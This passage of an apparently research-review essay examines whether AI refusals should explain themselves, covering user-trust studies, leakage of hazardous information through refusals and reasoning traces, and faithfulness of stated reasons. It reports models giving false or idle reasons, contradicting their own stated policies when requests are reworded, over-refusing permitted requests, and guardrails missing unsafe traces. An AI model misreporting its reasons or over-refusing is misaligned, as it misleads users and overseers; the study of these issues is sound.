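An earlier paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), also found that people dislike bare refusals. It compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about a model's technical limits and the other about restrictions from social policy. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating, and rated it less useful, appropriate and relevant than the factual, diverting and opinionated styles. They generally liked the diverting style. The studies measured reactions to the denial itself, so they don't establish whether people went on to trust the model more. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, since stock denials were common when it was written.

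The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closer to measuring trust. They divided 599 participants into five groups, and each person judged 18 replies from an AI system. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals per person, and two groups saw four per person. In each pair of groups, one read only "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also read that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

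Giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. People may lose patience with a system that keeps refusing, however well it explains its refusals. Or the reasons may have become repetitive, because people who saw four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. Reasons written for each question might have raised satisfaction more.

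Even when refusals were rare and came with reasons, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals. Each person in that group had received nine false answers.

Participants also rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and reliable and whether they intended to use it in future. Neither the refusals nor the reasons changed this overall score. However, in an exploratory question at the end, people who had read reasons had less negative views of AI refusals in general.

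The most relevant results for whether trust is well placed are the accuracy ratings that participants gave to each answer. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes admitted ignorance no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Extra trust would have been misplaced, because the researchers had made half of the answers false in every group. The experiment can't show whether people would notice if refusing did make a system's other answers more reliable.

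People differed in how much refusals bothered them. The researchers measured need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, by asking participants how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. People with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above average) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Ratings did not clearly differ among people with an average or low need for closure.

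People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. The people most drawn to a system that always answers may therefore also be the most easily misled by it. Reasons were linked to less negative views of refusals among people with an average or high need for closure, but not among those with a low need. Need for closure didn't change how much a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals.

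Only some of these findings apply to refusals on grounds of harm. The experiment's reasons for not answering, such as conflicting information, are close to the appeals to inability that Li and colleagues rarely found in refusals of harmful prompts. A user who is told that the model found conflicting information learns that there may be no good answer, whereas a user who receives an objection learns that the model is withholding an answer because it sees something wrong with the request. The experiment also left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion.

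The result about frequency probably carries over, since people can tire of repeated refusals whatever the grounds. The result about need for closure probably does too, because any refusal leaves the question open. But giving a reason may help much more or much less when the reason concerns the user's own request.

### When a reason sounds like blame

Psychologists use the term reactance, which goes back to Jack Brehm's work in 1966, for the urge to push back when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. Reactance is a problem for the argument that explaining a refusal softens it, because some reasons make a limit feel like a reprimand. A reason such as "That network is private" helps the user understand the limit. But if the reason implies that the user is a thief, the user may put more effort into arguing or getting round the refusal than into understanding it.

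Zappavigna (2025) studied the language of chatbot refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that they tend to regulate users' morals, often with a reprimand, even though they open with an apology.

The interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest that people listen for blame even in neutral wording. One user remembered feeling shame when a chatbot said it couldn't talk about something. Another had mentioned that one drink now tired them more than several used to, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a doctor. The user felt infantilised and began to wonder what would happen to the information they had already shared. The chatbot's reason was impersonal and had no moral content, but it failed because the user hadn't asked for medical advice, and kinder wording wouldn't have fixed that.

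Users in the study preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. Such a reason is easy to accept because it implies no wrongdoing, but it is false if the developers have ruled the topic out. It also isn't an objection to the request, so a model following the explained-objection norm can't use this gentlest kind of reason, although it can still avoid commenting on the user.

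For someone in distress, being refused may matter more than how the refusal is worded. One of the professionals thought that a person who already felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Still, the professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because they thought a model's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis.

Reactions can also change with time. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT recommended professional help, but later decided it had done the right thing. In the survey, people who read examples of refusals rated their short-term effects 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and their long-term effects 4.07, or about neutral. Ratings collected just after a refusal may therefore be lower than ratings collected later. But participants were imagining the long-term effects, and the examples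 came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where people are more likely to report bad experiences.

### Explained and unexplained removals on Reddit

Content moderation offers evidence about what people do after a refusal. On Reddit, moderators and bots remove posts that break a community's rules, but they explain only some of the removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined a sample of 32 million posts and found that explaining removals reduced the odds that later posts would be removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots, so an explanation may not need to come from a person to be useful.

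*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had lost a post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. A University of Florida summary describes similar results for about 10,000 users, whose later posts broke fewer rules after a removal, especially one that came with an explanation or guidelines.

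Explanations may also benefit people who only witness them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) found in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* that people who saw public explanations of moderation decisions later posted more than similar people who hadn't. A private chat has no bystanders, so an AI company would have to publish its rules to get this benefit.

These studies favour explained objection, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, moderators decide which removals to explain, and they may choose mistakes that are easy to correct. Someone who used the wrong title format can fix it and post again. Similarly, an honest shopkeeper whose question about shoplifting is declined can mention the shop and ask again. But no rewording would make a request for nerve agent instructions acceptable.

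The other weakness is that later removals can decrease either because users learned the rule or because they learned to avoid detection. The difference hardly matters on a hobby forum. For an AI company, however, it is a failure if a user learns to phrase a harmful request acceptably, even though the model would no longer refuse the user's next request.

A much larger study suggests that the type of explanation matters. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages sent on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Every removal in the data came with a message, so they compared different messages, not explained and unexplained removals. They estimated how likely each user was to have withdrawn from posting, kept having posts removed (which they call resistance), or carried on within the rules.

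Users resisted less after messages with more causal reasoning, and more after longer and more elaborate messages. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with a user's account. Users also resisted more after messages that addressed them directly, especially when the violation was serious. If people respond to chatbots similarly, the best explained objection is a short reason about the request, which also nearly satisfies the norm of brief refusal.

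People were also more likely to stay and follow the rules after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator, and the gap was larger for harmful content than for formatting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that automated messages feel impersonal and therefore less like a judgement. Chatbots may not have this advantage, because some users interviewed about mental health support thought of their chatbot as a friend, and one said that a refusal felt like losing a friend.

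The findings on resistance need particular caution. About half of the removals were due to the user's account, which might be new or have too little karma, Reddit's measure of how other users have voted on a person's posts. Someone who tried again too soon could lose another post and count as resisting without meaning to defy anyone. Moderators may also write longer messages to people they already expect to cause trouble, in which case the length would not have caused the conflict.

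### Whether explanations build deserved trust

The argument that models should explain their refusals because explanations build trust depends on several steps. The first is that giving a reason makes people think better of a refusal. The experiments support this for occasional refusals, as long as the reason doesn't read as an accusation.

It is less clear whether giving a reason improves people's opinion of the model. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a reason made people more willing to use the chatbot again. But they had exchanged only two messages with each chatbot, so a single refusal made up half of what they knew about it. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated the system after seeing at least 14 answers, and reasons made no difference to their overall opinion. A reason may matter most to people who have seen few of the model's answers.

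The argument's next step is that the extra trust is deserved, which the design used by Zheng and colleagues can partly test. Half of the refusals were mistakes, because they went to participants playing honest users such as the camper. A useful explanation should make people more accepting of justified refusals than of mistaken ones. Summing the terms of the study's regression for each motive gives the following gains from adding a reason to a bare refusal.

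| | Honest user, wrongly refused | Malicious user, rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in satisfaction | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gain in ethical appropriateness | 1.13 | 0.69 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by almost the same amount whether people had been rightly or wrongly refused, but it raised ratings of the refusal's ethical appropriateness more among the wrongly refused. They rated a bare refusal 1.08 points less appropriate than the rightly refused did, and a refusal with a reason 0.64 points less. This suggests that a reason can persuade people to accept a refusal they ought to dispute. However, only about 240 people saw each type of refusal with each motive, and the researchers didn't test this difference, so some of it may be chance.

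The paper concludes instead that malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than honest users did. It bases this on individual terms in the regression, one of which records whether the reply suited the user's motive. The motive and the type of reply determine the value of that term, so the terms can't be interpreted separately. Added together, they show that honest users were 0.66 points less satisfied with a bare refusal than malicious users were.

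A supporter of explained objection could answer that the participants had no chance to reply. A camper who is told that advice on lighting fires could help an arsonist can explain that the fire is for a campsite, but has to guess what went wrong if the model says only "I can't answer that." Well-placed trust might improve when the user corrects the model. Researchers could test this by letting people respond and counting how many honest and malicious users eventually get an answer. If giving a reason helped both groups equally, the model would be easier to persuade but no better at telling them apart.

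A company would please honest users far more by reducing false refusals, or by giving whatever help is safe, than by explaining its refusals better. For an honest user who would otherwise get a bare refusal, adding a reason raised satisfaction by 0.78 points, while partial help raised it by 2.38 and a full answer by 3.94. This is evidence against the last step of the argument, that explaining is a good way to build trust compared with the alternatives.

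A model can give a reason together with partial help, since a reason takes only a clause. The reason would also show users that the model is withholding something. Partial help's good ratings are suspect because it hides this. Where no part of the answer is safe to give, as with instructions for a nerve agent, a reason may be the most a model can add to its refusal.

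## What an explanation can give away

A request for nerve agent instructions is also a case where explaining the refusal could do real harm through leakage. Leakage is dangerous information that a reader knows or can work out after a refusal but didn't know before it. A refusal that only repeats the user's own words therefore leaks nothing, however alarming those words are.

### Purpose and mechanism

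Most reasons for refusing concern a request's purpose or consequences. An offender learns nothing from "This invades someone's privacy", since anyone planning to read a neighbour's messages already knows that. Naming the act is usually just as safe. The specific reasons that reduced false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment were sentences such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the user had already asked about counterfeiting.

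A reason about mechanism is riskier because it explains how the harm would happen. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His typology covers far more than refusals, but four of its types fit them well. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What spreads | A refusal that spreads it |
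|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | A specific detail | "I can't tell you that the code is 4417." |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or the knowledge that something is possible | "I can't help, because your plan would work." |
| Attention hazard | Which of many known possibilities matters most | "The second of your four plans is the one I can't discuss." |
| Signaling hazard | A hidden quality of the sender | "I can help with the first three steps but not the fourth." |

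All four refusals are one sentence long, so a limit on length would allow them.

The idea hazard is easy to overlook because the refusal contains no instructions. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, makes others more likely to try to replicate it. A knowledgeable model that confirms that an untested plan would work removes a doubt that might have stopped the user.

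The attention hazard weakens a common defence of giving specific reasons for a refusal, which is that the information is already public. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has to search through a vast number of possible methods, and that pointing to the most potent ones shortens the search even if every method is in a library.

Bostrom's examples of signaling hazards are about people, such as academics who avoid a subject because working on it would make them look like cranks. The idea applies only loosely to a model's limits, but a refusal can show where the model stops helping. Knowing this limit isn't dangerous in itself. It could help someone who wants to stay just inside the limit, but it also helps honest users learn what they can ask for.

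### Four possible routes

An abstract example shows how to measure leakage. Suppose a reader knows of four routes to some forbidden result, only one of which works, and considers them equally likely. If $p_i$ is the probability the reader gives to route $i$, the reader's uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

When four possibilities are equally likely, $H$ is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. The leakage is how much a refusal reduces $H$.

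| What the model does | Bits left | Bits leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses without a reason | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses because the result would hurt people | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses, but mentions that one route would fail | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Refuses because one particular route would work | 0 | 2 |
| Answers questions about three routes and refuses to discuss the fourth | 0 | 2 |

The general reason leaks no more than the bare refusal. In the last row, the model discusses the routes that don't work and refuses only the one that does, so the pattern of answers reveals the working route even if the refusal is a single word. Bits measure how much the reader learns, not how much harm the information could do, so two bits about a cupboard lock matter far less than two bits about a weapon.

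A refusal leaks nothing if the model would have given the same reply whichever route worked. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) reached a similar conclusion in *Simulatable auditing* about databases that answer questions about private records but refuse when an answer would expose someone. Suppose such a database has said that the highest of three salaries is £90,000, and a user asks for the higher of the first two. If that is also £90,000, the database can answer without exposing the third person's salary. If it is lower, the third person must earn £90,000, so the database refuses, but the refusal itself reveals that salary. The remedy is for the database to decide whether to refuse using only what the user already knows, so that it refuses the second question whatever the salaries are.

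OpenAI's approved reply to a question about whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5 explains the objection without revealing anything about the number, because the model declines whether or not it starts with a 5. If the model answered "no" whenever the number didn't start with a 5, a refusal would mean "yes".

Applied to the four routes, the principle would have the model refuse to discuss any of them, which would deprive honest users of three harmless answers. This creates a conflict with the effort to reduce false refusals. Suppose the reader asks about one route only, and the model always refuses to discuss the route that works and mistakenly refuses each of the others with probability $f$. After a refusal, the probability that this route works is

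$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75f} = \frac{1}{1+3f}$$

A refusal reveals more when the model refuses more accurately. If the model refuses everything, the probability stays at 25%. If it wrongly refuses one harmless route in five, the probability rises to 62.5%, and if it never makes a mistake, the probability rises to 100%.

This is rarely a good argument for tolerating false refusals. Someone who asks for nerve agent instructions already knows they are dangerous and learns nothing from a refusal. The problem arises only when the user doesn't know which of several innocent-looking questions touches on the danger. A conspicuous refusal can then also make the subject more appealing. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

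### Refusals that quote the secret

The closest thing to a direct measurement of leakage through refusals comes from *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which studied AI agents handling confidential data in trade documents. In 895 adversarial trials, the model already had a protected value in the text it was working from. It disclosed the value in 52 of its final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted the value while declining to provide it. These refusals made up about half of the leaks but occurred in only 3% of the trials, and three of the nine setups produced no leaks.

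A refusal can leak information in this way whether or not it gives a reason. In a separate test, Lee and Lee tried to protect certain fields either with written instructions or with software that applied the protection before the data reached the model. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases with the instructions and in none with the software, although the software missed sensitive values outside those fields. Such a filter can protect a company's records, but it can't remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned during training.

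A model can also give something away without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second model shown two of them could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

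Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word made most of them write conspicuously about something else. With GPT-5.4, the guesser chose the right story only 9% of the time, so anyone who reversed its guesses would have been right 91% of the time. The stronger instruction did protect the exact word, which guessers given up to 20 attempts named in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction.

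Short jokes, which averaged 12 words, revealed nothing about the secret. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A reply that doesn't change with the secret can't reveal it, which is an advantage of stock refusals. Length wasn't the only factor, though. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet for four of the five models tested, the guessers did little better than chance. Holtzman and West suggest that the rigid structure left less room for the secret to influence the writing. An explained objection in a fixed form, with one clause for the act and one for the consequence, should therefore reveal less than a long improvised one.

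These experiments involved creative writing and trade data, and neither compared brief refusals with explained objections on a dangerous subject. A researcher could make that comparison by asking specialists to estimate which of several routes would work, before and after they read refusals in each style. Without such a comparison, the claim that explained objections reveal more rests mainly on reasoning like the four-route example, which supports the claim only when the reason given is about mechanism.

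### Reasoning before a refusal

Many current models work through a request in a written reasoning trace before giving their final reply. A one-sentence refusal can follow pages of this reasoning, so the norm of brief refusal doesn't limit what a reader might learn from the trace.

OpenAI helped establish this arrangement with *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024). Guan, Joglekar and colleagues taught models the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before replying. A model trained this way can explain its whole objection in its reasoning trace and then give the user a short refusal.

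OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of these traces. In the Model Spec, it says this is because traces may include content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as answers the model considered, and because publishing them could help competitors. A user who sees only a summary can't tell which reason accounts for an omission.

The concern about leakage has some support. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 models and found their reasoning less safe than their final answers on most benchmarks. A larger study by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Chain of Risk*, gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored every reasoning trace and final answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, with higher scores for worse violations. On average, every model's traces scored worse than its answers.

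The average differences were tiny, however, and the largest was 0.028 points. Serious cases, in which the trace contained a severe violation but the answer didn't, ranged from 0.02% of prompts (about 8) for GPT-OSS-20B to 3.05% (about 1,250) for DeepMath-Zero-7B. In one case, a user asked how to poison someone's food. In its trace, the model considered dosage, taste and how to avoid detection. It then refused and urged the user to seek help.

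The reverse also happened, with a harmless-looking trace followed by a seriously harmful answer. This was more common than the first kind of failure in six of the 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages may understate the risk from refusals in particular, because they are shares of all prompts, many of which produced nothing harmful in the trace or the answer. For closed models, outsiders may also see only a summary of the trace.

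*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe. Two of the four models in that study had been edited to suppress refusals, so these rates aren't typical. Its results on guardrail models, which companies use to detect unsafe text, are more informative. Of the 18 tested, 14 did worse on traces than on either prompts or answers. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines how much unsafe text a model catches with how often its alarms are correct, was 86% on prompts, 70% on answers and 60% on traces. The best guardrail model scored 84% on traces. A company that wants to show traces and block only the dangerous ones would therefore be using most guardrail models on the kind of text they handle worst.

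*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that exploring dangerous details before refusing often doesn't help a model make better decisions, which weakens one reason for accepting the risk. In four open-weight models, a simple classifier could largely predict whether the model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. The predictions scored between 0.84 and 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the reasoning that followed had limited influence on the outcome. The result may not carry over to models trained differently, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a model must work through a harmful plan to reject it.

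Developers can also make the traces safer. Li, Hou and colleagues adjusted the internal state of a small model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, whenever it seemed closer to unsafe examples than to safe ones. On about 2,000 prompts, unsafe traces fell from 237 to 54 and unsafe answers from 212 to 161. The method reduced the model's general ability and requires access to its internals. If a trace is still too risky to publish, developers can instead publish a summary that keeps the general objection and leaves out the mechanism.

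### What honest users lose

Anthropic allows Claude to decline without giving any reason, but this makes it harder for an honest user to rephrase a request or dispute a mistake. A general reason removes much of this difficulty without leaking anything, so the case for a specific reason depends on how much more it would help an honest user.

Explaining a refusal probably gives away very little in most cases. A shopkeeper who is refused after asking how people get away with shoplifting only needs to know that the question sounded like a plan to steal. A toxicologist whose tenth question is refused after nine answers may need to know which detail caused the problem, but a malicious user would want to know the same thing. Withholding reasons therefore mainly burdens experts whose work is closest to the danger.

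Let $q$ be the share of people asking who mean harm, $s$ the chance that a specific reason gives one of them something they lacked, $H$ the resulting harm, and $b$ the extra benefit of the specific reason to an honest user. Withholding it is worthwhile if

$$q\,s\,H > (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose that the specific reason saves an honest user ten minutes, that one person in 10,000 means harm, and that the reason gives one in 1,000 of those who mean harm a piece of information they were missing. Withholding it from ten million people would prevent about one harmful disclosure, and honest users would lose about 100 million minutes, or 190 years. That is far too much time to lose to stop someone using a neighbour's wifi, but it is clearly justified if the disclosure could lead to a weapon that kills thousands of people. The figures are invented, and $s$ is especially hard to estimate, but the comparison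 shows why a single policy for all refusals would be a mistake.

Some honest users need to know how a danger works in order to stay safe. Someone who asks about mixing two cleaning products should hear that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, even though the warning also tells a malicious user what would happen. Bostrom notes that partial information is sometimes the danger, in which case providing more may be the best response, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

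Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. An AI company that can cite safety for any unexplained refusal could use it to hide a commercial motive or a badly written rule. This is a good reason to keep mechanisms secret only if they could contribute to severe harm and people can't easily find them elsewhere. It is also a good reason to publish the categories in advance. Even on those subjects, the model can say that it is declining and name the general concern. If it says "I can't help with this because it could contribute to a weapon", the toxicologist knows what kind of mistake to contest, and the model hasn't identified the detail.

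The same distinction applies to partial help. "I've left out the quantities" gives nothing away to a user who asked for them, because that user already knew they mattered. If the user asked only for a general explanation, the same sentence could reveal which part is most worth looking for.

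## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason that reveals nothing dangerous can still mislead the user. Part of Anthropic's 2022 case for explained objections was that they make a model's decisions visible. This assumes that the stated reason produced the refusal, an assumption that can fail in three ways. Suppose a user has forgotten the password to their own router and asks how to get back in, and the model refuses.

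| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "Resetting your own router is illegal." | Look up the law |
| False rule | "I never discuss routers." | Read the developer's published rules, or ask the model other questions about routers |
| Idle reason | "This could let someone into a network without permission." | Remove the feature the model objected to and see whether it still refuses |

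An idle reason is a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. For example, a model might say it refused because people misuse the instructions the user asked for, when it actually refused because the message contained the word "hack". People do misuse such instructions, but the stated reason won't help the user predict which requests the model will accept. Idle reasons are the hardest to detect because nothing in the reply looks wrong.

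### False facts

The Constitutional AI experiments provided an early example. The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful, and large models did about as well without the critiques. However, the critiques were comments on drafts, not reasons given to a user for a refusal.

Newer models also get facts wrong when they explain a rejection. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a factual question and several possible answers, each with a short profile. The models chose one answer, then named another they had ruled out and stated what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A model can make the same kind of mistake when it refuses a request, for example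 by overlooking the word "legal" in a question about legal insider trading.

### False rules

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies for 45 kinds of harm. The questions covered when a model would refuse, what exceptions it made, and whether a fictional or professional setting mattered. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations and measured how often their behavior matched their stated policies.

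| Model | Kinds of harm it claimed always to refuse | Policies too vague to test | Consistency score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

In most of the violations, a model had claimed that it always refused a kind of request and then complied with one. Rewording the request made this much more likely. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful prompts in their original form but 23% of the reworded versions. A model that tells one user "I never help with this" may therefore help another who phrases the request differently.

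The scores are rough. DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the stated policies even though it was one of the four models tested, and none of the four is current. The models also described their policies when asked, not while refusing someone.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The models did well overall, with a sensitivity of 2.4 to 3.5 on a scale where 0 is chance, but sensitivity fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests. A predictor with no bias towards either answer and a sensitivity of 2.4 is right about 88% of the time, and a 75% fall in sensitivity would reduce that to about 62%. False refusals probably cluster near the same boundary, so models may describe their own limits least accurately in the cases where honest users most need an accurate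 description.

### Eleven directions that trigger refusal

Researchers can also look for the causes of a refusal inside a model. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over 32 prompts that it should decline and over 32 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a "refusal direction", $r$. Adding it to the activations $x$ as the model writes pushes the model towards refusing:

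$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, Joad and colleagues found a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety, offensive content or professional advice. Two contained prompts that asked for things the model couldn't do or treated it as a person, two contained prompts that were incomplete or had no definite answer, and one came from a test of false refusals.

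The directions were clearly different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet they had almost the same effect on whether a model refused. In Google's Gemma model, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones.

The directions differed mainly in the reasons they produced. For each direction, the researchers took 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused, added the direction, and had a judge model sort the new replies into five categories. These are the results for Gemma.

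| Category | Directions for which it was the most common |
|---|---|
| Inability | Treating the model as a person (100%), unsupported requests (100%), questions with no definite answer (92%) |
| Safety or ethics | The other seven directions (56% to 100%) |
| Unclear request | Incomplete requests (76%) |
| No specific reason | None |
| No refusal | None |

For example, a model pushed along the direction for unsupported requests declined to help steal money from an old lady, saying it was a text-based AI without a body. Pushing along another direction produced "I'm not supposed to generate responses that are sexually suggestive in nature". The user had asked either about the theft or why the model had hit them, and the rule was relevant to neither.

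The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Llama, the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced a safety reason. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests usually produced no refusal.

The experiment shows that a model can give quite different reasons for the same decision, depending on something the user can't see. It doesn't show that the reasons given in ordinary refusals play no part in the decision, because the researchers pushed the models hard enough to make them refuse almost everything. That pressure may also have changed how the model interpreted the request. If it made the request seem incomplete, "I don't understand" would accurately report the model's judgement, even though the judgement was mistaken.

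*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar structure when it compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to danger. The two kinds shared a dominant direction, but each also had its own features. On this account, a model commits to refusing in general and then determines the type of refusal. The stated reason could therefore reflect a real internal difference and still explain little about why the model committed to refusing.

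Sometimes a safety filter, rather than the model, blocks the request. Li and colleagues found an error message indicating this in about 2% of the cases they tested.

### Rules that don't deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests cases where the obvious reason for refusing, that the request breaks a rule, is a bad one. The researchers used a model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In some, the rule was fair. In the rest, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. The researchers gave the requests to 18 configurations from seven model families.

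The models helped with 24.6% of requests to get round a defective rule and 4.2% of requests to get round a fair one. The other 75.4% of replies to the defective-rule requests count as refusals, even if they offered sympathy or legal alternatives instead of the help the user wanted. Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

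A judge model judged that in 56.5% of the refusals, the model had examined whether the rule's defect undermined the rule. Often this did not amount to admitting that the rule was bad, because a model could examine the question and side with the rule. The judge also found such examination more often than human reviewers did. Its negative verdicts were much more reliable, matching the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time. It is therefore safer to conclude that in at least four refusals out of ten, the model never considered whether the rule should be obeyed.

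The published totals also imply that, across all models, a model helped in about 26% of the cases where it examined the defect in writing and 23% of those where it didn't. Yet models were about six times as likely to help when the rule was defective as when it was fair. Something about the rule's merits influenced their decisions, but discussing those merits was only weakly associated with helping.

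A model can examine a rule's defect and still refuse without being inconsistent. It might agree that a rule is unfair but decline because the user could be arrested, and that may well be its real reason. The judge found such a harm, separate from the rule, in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, though it also overcounted these harms. The reply is suspect only if the model accepts that the rule is illegitimate and then gives the rule as its reason for refusing. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to remove the separate harms and ask again.

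### Does stated reasoning predict behaviour?

The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, such as one about a patient who differed in one or two details. They made each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without it and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

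$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, is 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle sounded reasonable, but it can't have decided both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

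These questions weren't refusals, and an explanation can help someone predict a model's behaviour without describing its cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations come from genuine introspection. It also argues that existing tests don't suit these explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same thing twice. That is a reasonable objection to calling the explanations faithful, but it matters less to someone who is rephrasing a request and only needs to predict what the model will accept.

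Rastogi's experiment tests causes more directly. When a model rejected an answer on the grounds that the answer's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. For example, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death, then chose that film once the profile included it. Across three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57), but three other models showed no clear effect. In another run, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned.

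Researchers could test refusals in the same way, by removing whatever the model objected to. They would have to change the request itself rather than just add an assurance from the user, because a model that still refuses after the user adds "it's my own router" may not believe the user.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. A reason written after "I can't" therefore can't have caused the refusal, although the same internal judgement may have produced both.

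For models that reason before replying, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each trace. In all four models, fixing the trace made the outcome much more consistent, so the trace influences whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that a classifier could largely predict refusals before the reasoning began. Both findings could be true if the trace mainly settles close cases, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline prompts. They scored how far each reply complied, so their results can't show whether the reason in a reply matches the one in the trace.

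### The value of an unreliable reason

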